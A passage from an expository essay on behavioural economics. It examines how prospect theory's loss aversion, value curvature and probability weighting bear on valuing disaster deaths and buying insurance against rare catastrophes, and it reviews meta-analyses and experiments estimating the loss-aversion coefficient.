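A catastrophe also tends to hit many people at once, and this seems to change how bad people think their own losses are. Manghi and Di Cagno gave subjects €20 and asked how much of it they would pay to remove a 5% chance of losing it all. In one condition each person had a separate draw, and in the other a single draw decided the outcome for everyone in the room. People offered less when they shared the risk, although the probability and size of their own loss were the same. Rheinberger and Treich cite a 2014 experiment by Friedl and colleagues with a similar result for insurance. Prospect theory can accommodate this if other people's losses lower the reference point, but it does not predict when that will happen.

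### Deaths

In the worst disasters, the main loss is human life. The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that people value lives much as the value function describes. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) contrasts this with two views of how people ought to value lives. If all lives are equally valuable, the harm should rise in proportion to the number of deaths. If a disaster threatens to wipe out a group or species, the last deaths should count for more than the first, because they also bring extinction.

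Slovic calls the flattening of people's responses *psychic numbing*. His main experimental evidence is a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, who asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease put 15,000 people at risk, and 100,000, about eleven times as many, when it put 290,000 at risk.

If these answers come from a power value function for deaths, its exponent β must satisfy

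15,000^β − 6,000^β = 290,000^β − 190,000^β

which gives a β of about 0.24. Doubling the number of deaths would then make a disaster only 18% worse. That is much stronger curvature than experiments with money have found, but the answers may have another source. People may have judged the institute partly by the proportion of patients it saved, which would make them demand more lives from a larger group even if they valued every death equally.

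The exponent can determine whether a rare disaster is valued as worse than a smaller, certain loss. Rheinberger and Treich recount that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. Both have the same expected number of deaths. With the 1992 parameters for money, the unlikely catastrophe is about 14 times as bad as the certain loss. With the same weighting curve and an exponent of 0.24, it is one five-hundredth as bad.

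Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. They define *catastrophe aversion* as preferring a less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number is the same. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to the opposite preference, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In a 1995 survey about the London Underground, for example, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite.

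The pattern is not universal. A survey about electricity generation found catastrophe aversion when the risk was a nuclear accident, and so did a study of 22 senior French administrators. The choices were all hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Fairness may also explain some of them, since people dislike condemning a few identifiable victims to spare a larger group from a shared risk.

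A clear preference for gambling with lives would not prove that the value function is convex. A person prefers a probability p of N deaths to a certain loss of pN lives whenever w(p) is smaller than p^β, which can happen because β is low or because the person underweights the probability. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* (2018) supports the second explanation. In hypothetical rescues from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea, people tended to choose the risky option. But when the experimenters measured value and weighting separately, most subjects had a concave value function, in which each further death counted for more than the last, and most underweighted the chance of the bad outcome, whether it was small or large.

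This reverses both halves of the usual account. Another experiment, which compared choices about lives with choices about public money, also found lower weights on possible losses of life. In *Prospect theory in the health domain*, Attema, Brouwer and l'Haridon (2013) found concave value for lost years of life, unlike the usual result for money. Dying earlier removes years closer to the present, so people who care more about the near future will mind each additional lost year more than the last.

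The wording of a problem can also change the curvature of the value function. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme leaves 400 dead for certain, and the other offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Seventy-eight percent chose the gamble. When the same programmes were described as saving 200 people for certain or offering a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. In the first version people count deaths as losses from a reference point where everyone lives, and in the second they count survivors as gains from one where everyone dies. In 2001, James Druckman described the programmes in terms of both deaths and survivors, and 43% chose the certain option, roughly halfway between his results for the two one-sided versions. A convex value function for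 deaths therefore describes how people respond when the outcomes are presented only as deaths.

Slovic also believes that concern can fall as the number of victims rises, which no version of the value function allows. In an Israeli experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people donated more to treat one child with cancer than to treat a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues report that the decline may begin with the second victim. They could reverse it by describing several victims as a single unit, so the decline may depend on how easily people picture the group.

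Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference in effectiveness between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. To explain the effect, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that people suppress their feelings when they expect helping a large group to be costly. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) accepts that this may contribute but rejects it as the only cause, partly because the original sample was small. These experiments all measure sympathy or donations, and a person who gives no more to eight children than to one might still pay more for a flood barrier that protects eight thousand people than for one that protects a thousand.

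## What loss aversion changes when a catastrophe is possible

Greater loss aversion does not raise the most a household will pay for insurance if the household counts both the premium and the possible damage as losses from its present wealth. Doubling λ makes both the flood and the premium seem twice as bad, so λ cancels out of the premium formula. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, a household facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 pays at most 439 for full cover, whatever its λ.

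Loss aversion matters only when a choice involves weighing a gain against a loss. This happens when accepting a danger brings a benefit, and it can also happen when a household measures gains and losses from a reference point other than its current wealth.

### The price of accepting a danger

Suppose the household could save money by moving to a cheaper house on a flood plain. It gains G in a year without a flood and ends up L worse off in a year with one. If the chance of a flood is p, the household accepts this mixed gamble when

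w⁺(1 − p)G^α > λw⁻(p)L^β

The smallest acceptable benefit is therefore

G = [λw⁻(p)L^β / w⁺(1 − p)]^(1/α)

With the 1992 parameters, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood has a weight of 0.0084, and the 999 in 1,000 chance of no flood has a weight of 0.977. The table shows the smallest acceptable G when L is 100,000. The λ of 2.25 is Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, and 1.31 and 1.955 are averages from later meta-analyses.

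| λ | Smallest acceptable benefit | The same without probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 39 |
| 1.31 | 610 | 53 |
| 1.955 | 970 | 84 |
| 2.25 | 1,130 | 98 |

Someone who cared only about expected value would ask for about 100. Someone with a λ of 2.25 who did not distort probabilities would ask for almost the same amount, because loss aversion would roughly offset diminishing sensitivity.

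Probability weighting has a much larger effect than loss aversion here. Raising λ from 1 to 2.25 multiplies the required benefit by 2.5, while weighting multiplies it by almost 12. The effect of λ is the same at every probability, but the effect of weighting grows as the catastrophe becomes rarer, from a factor of about 5 at a probability of 1 in 100 to about 130 at 1 in a million. For the rarest disasters, the choice of weighting formula therefore matters far more than whether λ is 1.3 or 2.25.

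The same inequality gives the largest chance of catastrophe that a person will accept for a given benefit. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) uses probability thresholds of this kind to describe attitudes to risk. For a benefit of 1,000 and a possible loss of 100,000, someone who goes by expected value accepts a chance of up to 1 in 101. With the 1992 weights and curvature, the limit is about 1 in 370 if λ is 1 and about 1 in 1,200 if λ is 2.25.

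Loss aversion also widens the gap between what people would pay to remove a risk and what they would demand to take it on. With a λ of 2.25, the household would pay at most 439 to remove its flood risk but would demand 1,130 to accept the same risk. With a λ of 1, the two amounts are nearly equal, at 439 and 450. A survey that asks what people would pay for safety will therefore produce a lower value than one that asks what they would accept to give it up.

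These calculations are simple because Tversky and Kahneman estimated the same exponent for gains and losses. If the exponents differ, the answer depends on the unit of money. With the meta-analytic averages of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, the required benefit for a given λ is about 50% higher if the analyst enters the sums in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without its exponents and unit.

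### Counting from a different reference point

λ cancels only if the household treats the premium as a loss from its present wealth. Ulrich Schmidt (2012) considers two other reference points in *Insurance Demand under Prospect Theory*.

The first reference point is what the household would have without insurance, which is its full initial wealth if there is no flood and that wealth minus the flood loss L if there is one. Measured from this point, staying uninsured brings neither a gain nor a loss. Buying insurance is a gamble that loses the premium in a year without a flood and gains the payout minus the premium in a year with one. Loss aversion makes this gamble less attractive.

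The second reference point is the household's wealth after buying full insurance. Staying uninsured is now the gamble. The household gains the saved premium if there is no flood and loses the damage minus the premium if there is one, so loss aversion becomes a reason to insure.

Schmidt assumes a fair premium, undistorted probabilities and the same exponent α for gains and losses. Counting from what the household would have without insurance, an amount of cover C has the value

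V = [p(1 − p)^α − λ(1 − p)p^α]C^α

The expression in brackets does not depend on C. If it is positive, more cover is always better, so the household insures fully. If it is negative, any cover is worse than none. The same argument applies when the household counts from full insurance. With k = λ^(1/(1−α)), it insures fully if

p > k/(1 + k), counting from its wealth without insurance

p > 1/(1 + k), counting from full insurance

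and buys nothing at lower probabilities. With the 1992 parameters, k is about 860. A household that counts from its wealth without insurance therefore buys fair cover only if the loss is at least 99.9% likely. One that counts from full insurance buys it whenever the probability is above 0.12%.

From either reference point, people are more likely to insure as the loss becomes more probable. Because of diminishing sensitivity, each dollar counts for more in a small sum than in a large one, and the fair premium for a rare loss is small compared with the damage. Schmidt offers this as an explanation for why many people refuse subsidized flood insurance but pay high prices to insure their phones.

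The explanation is fragile because small changes in the parameters move the threshold a long way. For a household whose reference point is full insurance, the threshold is about 1 in 860 with the 1992 values, so the household in the example narrowly refuses fair cover. The threshold rises to about 1 in 270 if λ is lowered to 1.955, and to about 1 in 10 if λ is lowered to 1.31. With a λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.7, close to the meta-analytic averages, it is about 6%. With Schmidt's alternative exponent of 0.5, it is 16.5%.

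Schmidt leaves out probability weighting because the evidence on rare events is unclear. If we put the 1992 weights back, the household would pay at most the following premiums to insure against its 1 in 1,000 risk, for which the fair premium is 100.

| Reference point | λ = 1 | λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before any flood | 439 | 439 |
| Wealth without insurance, with or without a flood | 815 | 326 |
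| Wealth after buying full insurance | 449 | 1,120 |

Loss aversion can lower the premium, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the reference point. Probability weighting also reverses Schmidt's result about probability. A household whose reference point is full insurance and whose λ is 2.25 would pay about 11 times the fair premium at a probability of 1 in 1,000, 7 times at 1 in 100 and 3 times at 1 in 10, so it is again most eager to insure the rarest losses. Schmidt's model therefore explains the neglect of unlikely disasters only for people who do not overweight small probabilities.

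### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, propose that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. The utility of wealth w with reference point r is

u(w|r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

Here m is ordinary utility from consumption, and μ adds the feeling of gain or loss, with losses counting for more than equal gains. If a person was unsure what to expect, the reference point r is a gamble, and the person compares each outcome with everything that might have happened.

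Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the theory with a 50% chance of having to pay $100, which a person can insure against for $55. Someone who expected to pay nothing sees the $55 as a loss and, because of diminishing sensitivity, prefers to gamble. Someone who had planned to pay the $55 feels no loss in doing so, as with an ordinary household cost. Going uninsured would give that person an even chance of losing $45 or gaining $55 relative to the plan, which is unattractive if losses count twice as much as gains. Loss aversion therefore favours insurance when the premium is planned.

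Timing matters too. People who commit to insurance long before the outcome have time to get used to the expense, so the premium is part of their expectations by the time they learn whether they needed the cover. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this the right description of most insurance choices. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2016), in *Appendix to Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, show that such a person gives a possible loss the weight

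p[1 + Λ(1 − p)], where Λ = η(λ − 1)

and η is the importance of gains and losses relative to consumption. If consumption utility is a straight line and Λ is 1, the household would pay almost 200 to remove its 1 in 1,000 risk, twice the fair premium. The multiple stays close to 2 however rare the loss becomes. Expectation-based loss aversion alone therefore cannot produce the huge premiums for tiny risks that probability weighting can.

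The formula has an awkward consequence when Λ is above 1, which it must be if people are at least twice as sensitive to losses as to gains. Once a loss is almost certain, making it even more likely reduces what the person would pay for full insurance. The person dislikes uncertainty so much that a nearly certain loss is easier to bear than a less certain one.

Barseghyan and colleagues also prove that data of this kind cannot separate loss aversion from probability weighting. If people weight probabilities by a function π and also have expectation-based loss aversion, they choose exactly as if they had no loss aversion and weighted probabilities by π(p)[1 + Λ(1 − π(p))] instead. An economist who infers overweighting from insurance purchases may therefore be measuring loss aversion as well.

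Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the reference point hardly matters for very large stakes, because consumption utility outweighs feelings of gain and loss. In their example, a person with an even chance of ending up with $500,000 or $1.5 million would pay between $128,000 and $139,000 to avoid the gamble, whatever the person had expected. But they chose the utility functions to make consumption dominate at that scale. Their general result also requires a gamble whose outcomes are widely spread, with little probability near the reference point. A rare catastrophe does not meet that condition, since in 999 years out of 1,000 nothing happens.

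With the same utility functions, the reference point can greatly change how much a person will pay to insure against a rare disaster. Take a person with $1 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900,000. They will pay at most about $1,280 for insurance if the risk and the offer both come as a surprise, but up to about $2,330 if they commit to the purchase well in advance. The disaster is almost equally bad in both cases. The amounts differ because the feeling of loss makes a surprise premium almost twice as painful as a planned one of the same size.

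Both figures leave out probability weighting. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this omission will make some of their model's predictions about insuring against low-probability losses wrong.

### Which reference point people use

In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) asked 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova to make 70 choices between gambles. Each person had a one in three chance of playing one of their choices for real, and those who did won, on average, more than half the average weekly salary. The researchers then estimated which of six rules best explained each person's choices.

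About 30% of subjects used the status quo as their reference point, and about 30% used the highest amount they could be sure of getting. About 20% compared each gamble with its own possible outcomes, as people do in Kőszegi and Rabin's model when they commit early, and 6% used the gamble's expected value. In an insurance decision, the highest sure amount is wealth after buying full cover, which is Schmidt's second reference point. If these shares carried over to floods, two neighbours with the same λ and weights could have maximum premiums of 439 and 1,120. But every payoff in the experiment was positive, so nobody lost their own money, and people who use a cautious reference point for winnings may not use it for a ruinous loss.

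Other experiments also suggest that people differ in their reference points. *Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, found that the status quo was the most common reference point, followed by the earnings the experimenter had told subjects to expect. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009) changed what people expected to earn from a task, and their effort changed as expectation-based theories predict. This is good evidence that expectations can shift a reference point, but it concerns work and ordinary pay, not insurance.

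Insurance decisions are a more direct test, because each reference point implies a different relationship between loss aversion and demand. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the loss aversion of 1,730 people and let them insure any share of a possible $3 loss. People whose loss aversion was one standard deviation higher bought about 4% more cover. The direction of this effect fits a reference point of full insurance or planned spending, but the effect is small.

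Their subjects also bought more cover when the loss was more likely, as Schmidt predicts, but many did not choose all or nothing. At a 5% chance of loss, subjects chose no cover 37% of the time and full cover 19% of the time. At a 70% chance, they chose partial cover 72% of the time. The all-or-nothing prediction therefore fits the choices best at the lowest probability tested, which is 50 times the household's chance of loss.

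Data from outside the laboratory suggest the opposite. Hwang (2024), in *Behavioral aspects of household portfolio choice*, found that loss-averse older Americans were less likely to own term life insurance, which pays out only if the holder dies within a set period, and more likely to own whole life insurance, which includes savings. Hwang suggests that people judge insurance in isolation as a gain or a loss, so loss-averse people focus on the premium and neglect the larger loss it would cover. Feng, Du and Hennessy (2019) found in a survey of American corn and soybean farmers that the median farmer would pay no more than the subsidized price for crop insurance, even though subsidies cover half or more of most premiums. They too attribute this to loss aversion about the premium.

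Both results are consistent with a household that measures gains and losses against what it would have without insurance. Neither is strong evidence for that reference point, since loss-averse people may differ from others in wealth or in their trust of insurers, and farmers may misjudge their risk. Even with an exact measurement of λ, researchers cannot tell whether loss aversion makes a person more or less likely to insure against a catastrophe unless they know which reference point that person is using.

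## Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient

Researchers disagree about the size of λ as well as its effect on insurance. The largest meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), puts the mean at 1.955. A smaller one, *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018), puts it at 1.31. In surveys of the American public, about half of people have a λ below 1, which means they give gains more weight than equal losses.

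### From a coin flip to a coefficient

Experimenters usually measure λ with a mixed gamble on a coin flip. Suppose a person will risk losing $100 only if they could win at least $200. At $200 the gamble is exactly as good as not playing, which has a value of zero:

w⁺(0.5)v(200) + w⁻(0.5)v(−100) = 0

With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, this gives

λ = [w⁺(0.5) / w⁻(0.5)] × 200^α / 100^β

If value is proportional to money and the gamble's two outcomes have equal weight, λ is 200/100, or 2. Other assumptions give a different λ for the same choice.

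| Assumptions | λ |
|---|---|
| Value proportional to money, equal weights | 2.00 |
| Value proportional to money, 1992 weights | 1.85 |
| Exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses, equal weights | 1.84 |
| Exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses, 1992 weights | 1.71 |
| Exponent of 0.5 for gains and losses, equal weights | 1.41 |
| Exponents of 0.67 and 0.71, equal weights, amounts in dollars | 1.32 |
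| The same, amounts in cents | 1.10 |
| The same, amounts in thousands of dollars | 1.74 |

Diminishing sensitivity lowers the estimate of λ because the second $100 of winnings is worth less than the first. Part of the person's reluctance therefore comes from the shape of the value function rather than a special dislike of losses. Probability weighting also lowers the estimate here. On the 1992 curves, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, which makes the gamble less attractive even without loss aversion.

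The last three rows of the table differ only in the unit of money, which affects λ whenever the exponents for gains and losses differ. Brown and colleagues point out that this dependence disappears if the exponents are equal or if the value function is exponential. Of the 522 distinct estimates in their data, 302 use power functions, and only 190 of those assume the same exponent for gains and losses.

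### Competing definitions

Researchers can agree on a person's value function, v, and still disagree about that person's loss aversion, because they define it differently. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account compares gains and losses of equal size, so the natural coefficient is −v(−x)/v(x), averaged over the amounts in the experiment. In 1992 they implicitly used the same ratio at a single unit of money, −v(−1)/v(1), which is the λ in their formula. In 2005 Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker proposed dividing the slope of v just below zero by its slope just above zero, which measures only the kink at the reference point.

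With a power function and equal exponents, all of these coefficients are the same number. With unequal exponents they separate, because the ratio of values at an amount x becomes

−v(−x)/v(x) = λx^(β−α)

With exponents of 0.67 for gains (α) and 0.71 for losses (β), and a λ of 1.955, the ratio of the value of a loss to that of an equal gain rises from 1.955 at $1 to 2.35 at $100 and 3.10 at $100,000. The ratio of slopes also contains the factor x^(β−α), which approaches zero as x does. The 2005 definition, which uses the ratio of slopes at zero, therefore gives a coefficient of zero, the most extreme loss tolerance possible, even though a person with these parameters would turn down any ordinary even bet. If α were the larger exponent, the coefficient would be infinite. The slope definition suits functions such as the exponential, which have a finite slope at zero.

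Brown and colleagues also list stricter definitions. One, from David Bowman, Deborah Minehart and Matthew Rabin in 1999, requires every further dollar of loss to matter more than any further dollar of gain. The 1992 value function does not meet this definition even with a λ of 2.25, because an extra dollar matters less at a loss of $100,000, where the slope is 0.50, than at a gain of $1, where it is 0.88.

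The choice of definition seems to matter less in practice than this suggests. About 85% of the estimates use Kahneman and Tversky's definition. Those that use Köbberling and Wakker's are about 0.25 higher (credible interval −0.23 to 0.66).

### Three meta-analyses

Brown and colleagues tried to collect every empirical paper that estimated a loss-aversion coefficient (λ). A database search in 2017 returned 1,547 papers. After reading them and asking other economists for more, they kept 150 papers, published or circulated between 1992 and 2017, which contain 607 estimates. About half of the studies are laboratory experiments. The rest include field experiments, studies of stock prices and television game shows, and one study of capuchin monkeys. The search excluded papers that measured only the gap between buying and selling prices, because most of their authors had not set out to estimate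 λ.

The raw estimates have a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, and 94% are above 1. The estimates depend heavily on how a paper summarizes its subjects. Some papers fit one λ to everyone's choices together, and others estimate a λ for each person and report the mean or the median. In the 85 cases that report both, the means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few people with very high coefficients pull the means up, and averaging also distorts the result because λ is a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of one person who counts losses double and another who counts gains double. Their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two attitudes are equal and opposite.

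The simplest statistical model that Brown and colleagues tried treats all the estimates as independent and gives a mean of 1.81. Their preferred model allows for a long upper tail and groups estimates by paper, since a single paper can contribute as many as 53. It gives a mean of 1.955, with a 95% credible interval of 1.820 to 2.102. That interval is narrow because it describes the average of the whole literature, and individual papers vary much more. Given the estimated spread, about 95% of papers would have an average λ between 0.9 and 3.8, and the median paper would be at 1.83.

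Study characteristics explain little of this variation (14.4% in the 2021 version of the analysis). Estimates are 0.27 lower in papers that report the median person's coefficient than in papers that report the mean. Field experiments have estimates about 0.55 higher than laboratory experiments, though the interval for this difference just includes zero. Estimates are similar whether the money is real or hypothetical.

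Walasek and colleagues were far more selective, using only published experiments on mixed gambles for which they could get the raw data. They fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory, with one exponent for both gains and losses, to every dataset rather than averaging the published coefficients. This gave 19 estimates from 17 articles, with a mean of 1.31 and a lower interval bound of 1.1. Zeif and Yechiam note that only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

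The remaining meta-analysis, by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), pools 109 estimates from 33 studies of how shoppers choose between brands, where a loss is a price or quality worse than the shopper's reference point. The basic estimate is 1.49, and it rises to 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. Because Neumann and Böckenholt averaged the logarithms of λ, their estimate is better compared with the median of 1.83 in Brown and colleagues' model than with the mean of 1.955. The gap between shopping and the wider literature is then small. But shoppers choosing between brands are not accepting or refusing gambles, so the result provides little evidence about loss aversion in risky choices.

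### Why the averages differ

The large gap is between Walasek and colleagues' average of 1.31 and Brown and colleagues' average of 1.955. The two analyses differ in both the studies they selected and the model they used, so the averages alone cannot show which difference mattered more. The choice of value function is probably not the main reason, because in Brown and colleagues' data, estimates that assume the same exponent for gains and losses differ little from those that assume separate exponents or a linear function.

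Selective publication could account for some of the gap. If researchers leave results without loss aversion unpublished, the published coefficients will be too high on average. To check for this, Brown and colleagues plotted each estimate against its standard error. Without selection, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the mean. They found many more above it than below, and a cluster of very precise estimates close to 1. This pattern would appear if the true λ were about 1 and journals published imprecise results only when they were high.

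Brown and colleagues reject that reading. A coefficient cannot fall below zero, so low estimates have less room to vary and automatically get smaller standard errors. The cluster also appears only among papers that reported standard errors, and it is hard to see why journals would be biased only towards those. Estimates from unpublished papers were just 0.25 lower than those from published ones, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Brown and colleagues conclude that about 1.7 is a lower bound for the true mean. That conclusion is too confident, since only 20 of the 150 papers were unpublished, and a researcher who found no loss aversion may never have written a paper.

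Zeif and Yechiam argue that the design of the tasks inflates estimates of λ. Many experiments present a list of gambles in which the gain is fixed and the loss grows, such as a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $10, $25, $50 or $100. The experimenter estimates λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses. Nearly every answer on this list implies a λ above 1, and someone equally likely to stop at any point would have an average λ above 3. Careless answers and a habit of picking something near the middle therefore both look like loss aversion.

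To test this, they first repeated an earlier team's list with 400 people online, in which the gain was $6 and most of the losses were smaller. Only 23% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average λ was 1.59 when the losses rose in order and 1.32 when the order was random. They then gave another 401 people losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8, centred on the gain. In this group, 51% accepted the even bet, and the average λ was 0.92.

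The even bet was identical in both experiments, so the change in acceptance is strong evidence that the other items on a list affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the true λ for small sums is 1. People who favour the middle of a list will look loss averse when the losses are mostly small and neutral when they are centred on the gain, regardless of how they feel about losing money. The choices were also hypothetical, and loss aversion reappeared with $100 at stake.

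### Representative samples

About half of the studies in Brown and colleagues' data used university students or staff as participants. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, measured λ in three surveys of representative American samples, with 3,000 people in total and real payments. A computer chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, so it could estimate λ and the curvature of the value function within 10 or 20 choices. The surveys also included gambles with a negative expected value, which many earlier experiments had left out. Without such gambles, an experiment that takes zero as the reference point can't detect strong loss tolerance.

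One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. In the main sample of the public, 60% accepted the bet, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict these figures were close for the students, at 31%, but expected only 30% of the public to accept.

Across the three surveys, 57%, 47% and 55% of people had a λ below 1. Among students, the shares were 32%, 22% and 16%, and the average across eleven earlier studies was 33%. In the main sample, the most loss-tolerant third had a λ below 0.57 and the most loss-averse third had a λ above 1.23, so most of the American public has a λ well below the averages in the meta-analyses.

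A general taste for gambling does not explain the result, since only 39% of the same sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. The result also does not depend on the adaptive questions, because the share of loss-tolerant people was 54% and 42% on two conventional lists. Allowing separate exponents for gains and losses raised the share from 57% to 68%.

A more serious worry is that participants could not lose their own money. Their losses came out of money the experimenters had just given them ($15 in the longer set of questions), which people may treat as a windfall. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people count every outcome as a gain on top of what they had before the survey. It predicted 59% of choices in the longer set, against 74% for the standard model, and did little better than guessing in the shorter one. The students were also playing with money they had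 been given, and most were still loss averse, so the windfall probably doesn't explain the difference between students and the public, though it could have lowered λ in both groups.

Confusion is harder to rule out. People with low scores on a reasoning test accepted 74% of mixed gambles with a positive expected value and 60% of those with a negative one, while high scorers accepted 65% and 35%. Low scorers therefore responded much less to expected value, and some of their apparent loss tolerance may be inattention to the amounts. However, 53% of the remaining participants were still loss tolerant after Chapman and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check, and people with a lower λ also reported more gambling outside the survey.

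Other general-population studies give mixed results. Delavande and colleagues reported in 2023 that 43% of a representative sample was loss tolerant. In 2021, Blake and colleagues estimated that λ for the United Kingdom was between 1.21 and 2.41. Earlier, von Gaudecker and colleagues found a median of 2.38, but none of their 56 gambles had a negative expected value, and the median ranged from 0.12 to 4.47 depending on the model's assumptions. Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper observed in 2012 that economists had "eyed with great suspicion" any estimate far from two. If so, researchers may have settled on assumptions that brought their estimates close to two.

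### Even odds and moderate stakes

None of these averages comes from choices about catastrophes. Every gamble in Chapman and colleagues' adaptive questions had even odds, like those behind the 1992 estimate. In their meta-analysis of the wider literature, Brown and colleagues recorded each study's subjects, type of reward, method and continent, but not the size of the stakes or the chance of losing. Readers therefore can't tell from it how many estimates involve large stakes or small probabilities.

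In *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?*, Busch and Pachur note that researchers have traditionally studied loss aversion by giving people full descriptions of the gambles. The resulting estimates may therefore not apply to floods, which homeowners know mainly from experience.

Coin flips are a popular and sensible way to estimate λ because the weights on the gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the estimate hardly depends on the weighting formula. When the loss is rare, the estimate can change greatly with the formula. Suppose a household will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 only if it gains at least 1,000 when the loss does not occur. If value is proportional to money and probabilities are undistorted, its λ is about 10. With the 1992 weights and exponents, λ is 2.0. With the same exponents and the one-parameter Prelec curve at a sensitivity of 0.68, it is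 0.7. The same choice could therefore indicate extreme loss aversion, the textbook amount or loss tolerance. Measuring λ for catastrophes would require knowing the weight people give to a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is uncertain.

Analysts who apply a coin-flip λ to a disaster assume that the coefficient is the same at every probability and scale of loss. If it is, loss tolerance would not make people reckless about rare disasters. With the 1992 weights and exponents, a household with a λ of 0.57 would still demand about 240 to accept the 1 in 1,000 risk, more than twice the expected loss. If it did not overweight small probabilities, it would accept the risk for about 20.

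## Whether loss aversion is stable

The dispute over whether λ is constant mixes up several claims. λ could depend on the amount of money at stake or on the other gambles people see at the same time. One person's λ could also vary from month to month or change after a disaster. Evidence about one of these possibilities is weak evidence about the others.

### Small and large stakes

If gains and losses have the same exponent, Tversky and Kahneman's value function implies that the size of the stakes does not affect whether a person accepts an *even bet*, a coin flip that wins or loses the same sum. Dividing the sum by ten divides the value of both outcomes by the same factor, so someone who refuses an even bet of $100 should also refuse one of $10.

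Ert and Erev (2013), who are sceptical of loss aversion, tested whether people's willingness to bet changes with the stakes in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*. They offered 46 students bets with equal chances of winning or losing the same amount, and played one randomly chosen problem for real money. When the stake was 10 sheqels (about $3), 48% accepted, but only 22% accepted at 100 sheqels. The same students also became more cautious when they could not lose. Given a choice between a sure 10 sheqels and a 50% chance of 20, 43% gambled, but only 26% did when the amounts were ten times larger. Much of the drop in accepted bets may therefore reflect a general dislike of risk at higher stakes rather than a special dislike of losses.

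Even the way a sum is written can affect whether people accept a bet. When Ert and Erev asked students whether they wanted to play an even bet of 1,000 agoras, 32% said yes. In another group, 53% agreed to the same bet when it was described as 10 sheqels. In 2008 Erev, Ert and Eldad Yechiam had found a similar effect in repeated investment choices. One option was a risky asset that had a high average return but frequent losses. People chose it 51% of the time when its payoffs were small numbers, compared with 30% in an earlier experiment that used numbers a hundred times larger.

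Zeif and Yechiam tested a wider range of stakes, again with the range of losses centred on the gain. The average λ was 1.16 at $40 and 1.54 at $100. In one experiment with real payments, where losses came out of $8 the researchers had provided, 69% of participants accepted an even bet of $6 and the average λ was 0.64.

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, object that an even bet does not measure λ cleanly, because a 50% chance may have different weights for gains and losses. Their own method needs no assumption about the weights. They start with a gain G and find the loss L that makes a coin flip between the two exactly as good as nothing:

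w⁺(0.5)v(G) + w⁻(0.5)v(−L) = 0

They then find the sure gain g that is as good as a 50% chance of G, and the sure loss l that is as bad as a 50% chance of L. The value of g is w⁺(0.5)v(G) and the value of −l is w⁻(0.5)v(−L), so the equation above becomes

v(g) = −v(−l)

When a gain g exactly offsets a loss l, λ is g/l. Someone who needs a gain of €14 to offset a loss of €10 has a λ of 1.4.

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used this method with 266 students in Rotterdam, with hypothetical amounts. One group faced a G of €10 and the other a G of €2,000. The median λ was 1.24 in the €10 group and 1.35 in the €2,000 group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a comparison based on each group's median answers showed a significant rise, from 1.41 to 1.68. λ may therefore increase with the stakes, but much less than the sceptics' results suggest.

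The table shows how many people accepted even bets in these experiments.

| Experiment | Stake | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ert and Erev, students | 10 sheqels | 48% |
| | 100 sheqels | 22% |
| Zeif and Yechiam, online adults | $10 | 64% |
| | $20 | 50% |
| | $40 | 35% |
| | $100 | 34% |
| Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, students | €10 | 24% |
| | €2,000 | 20% |

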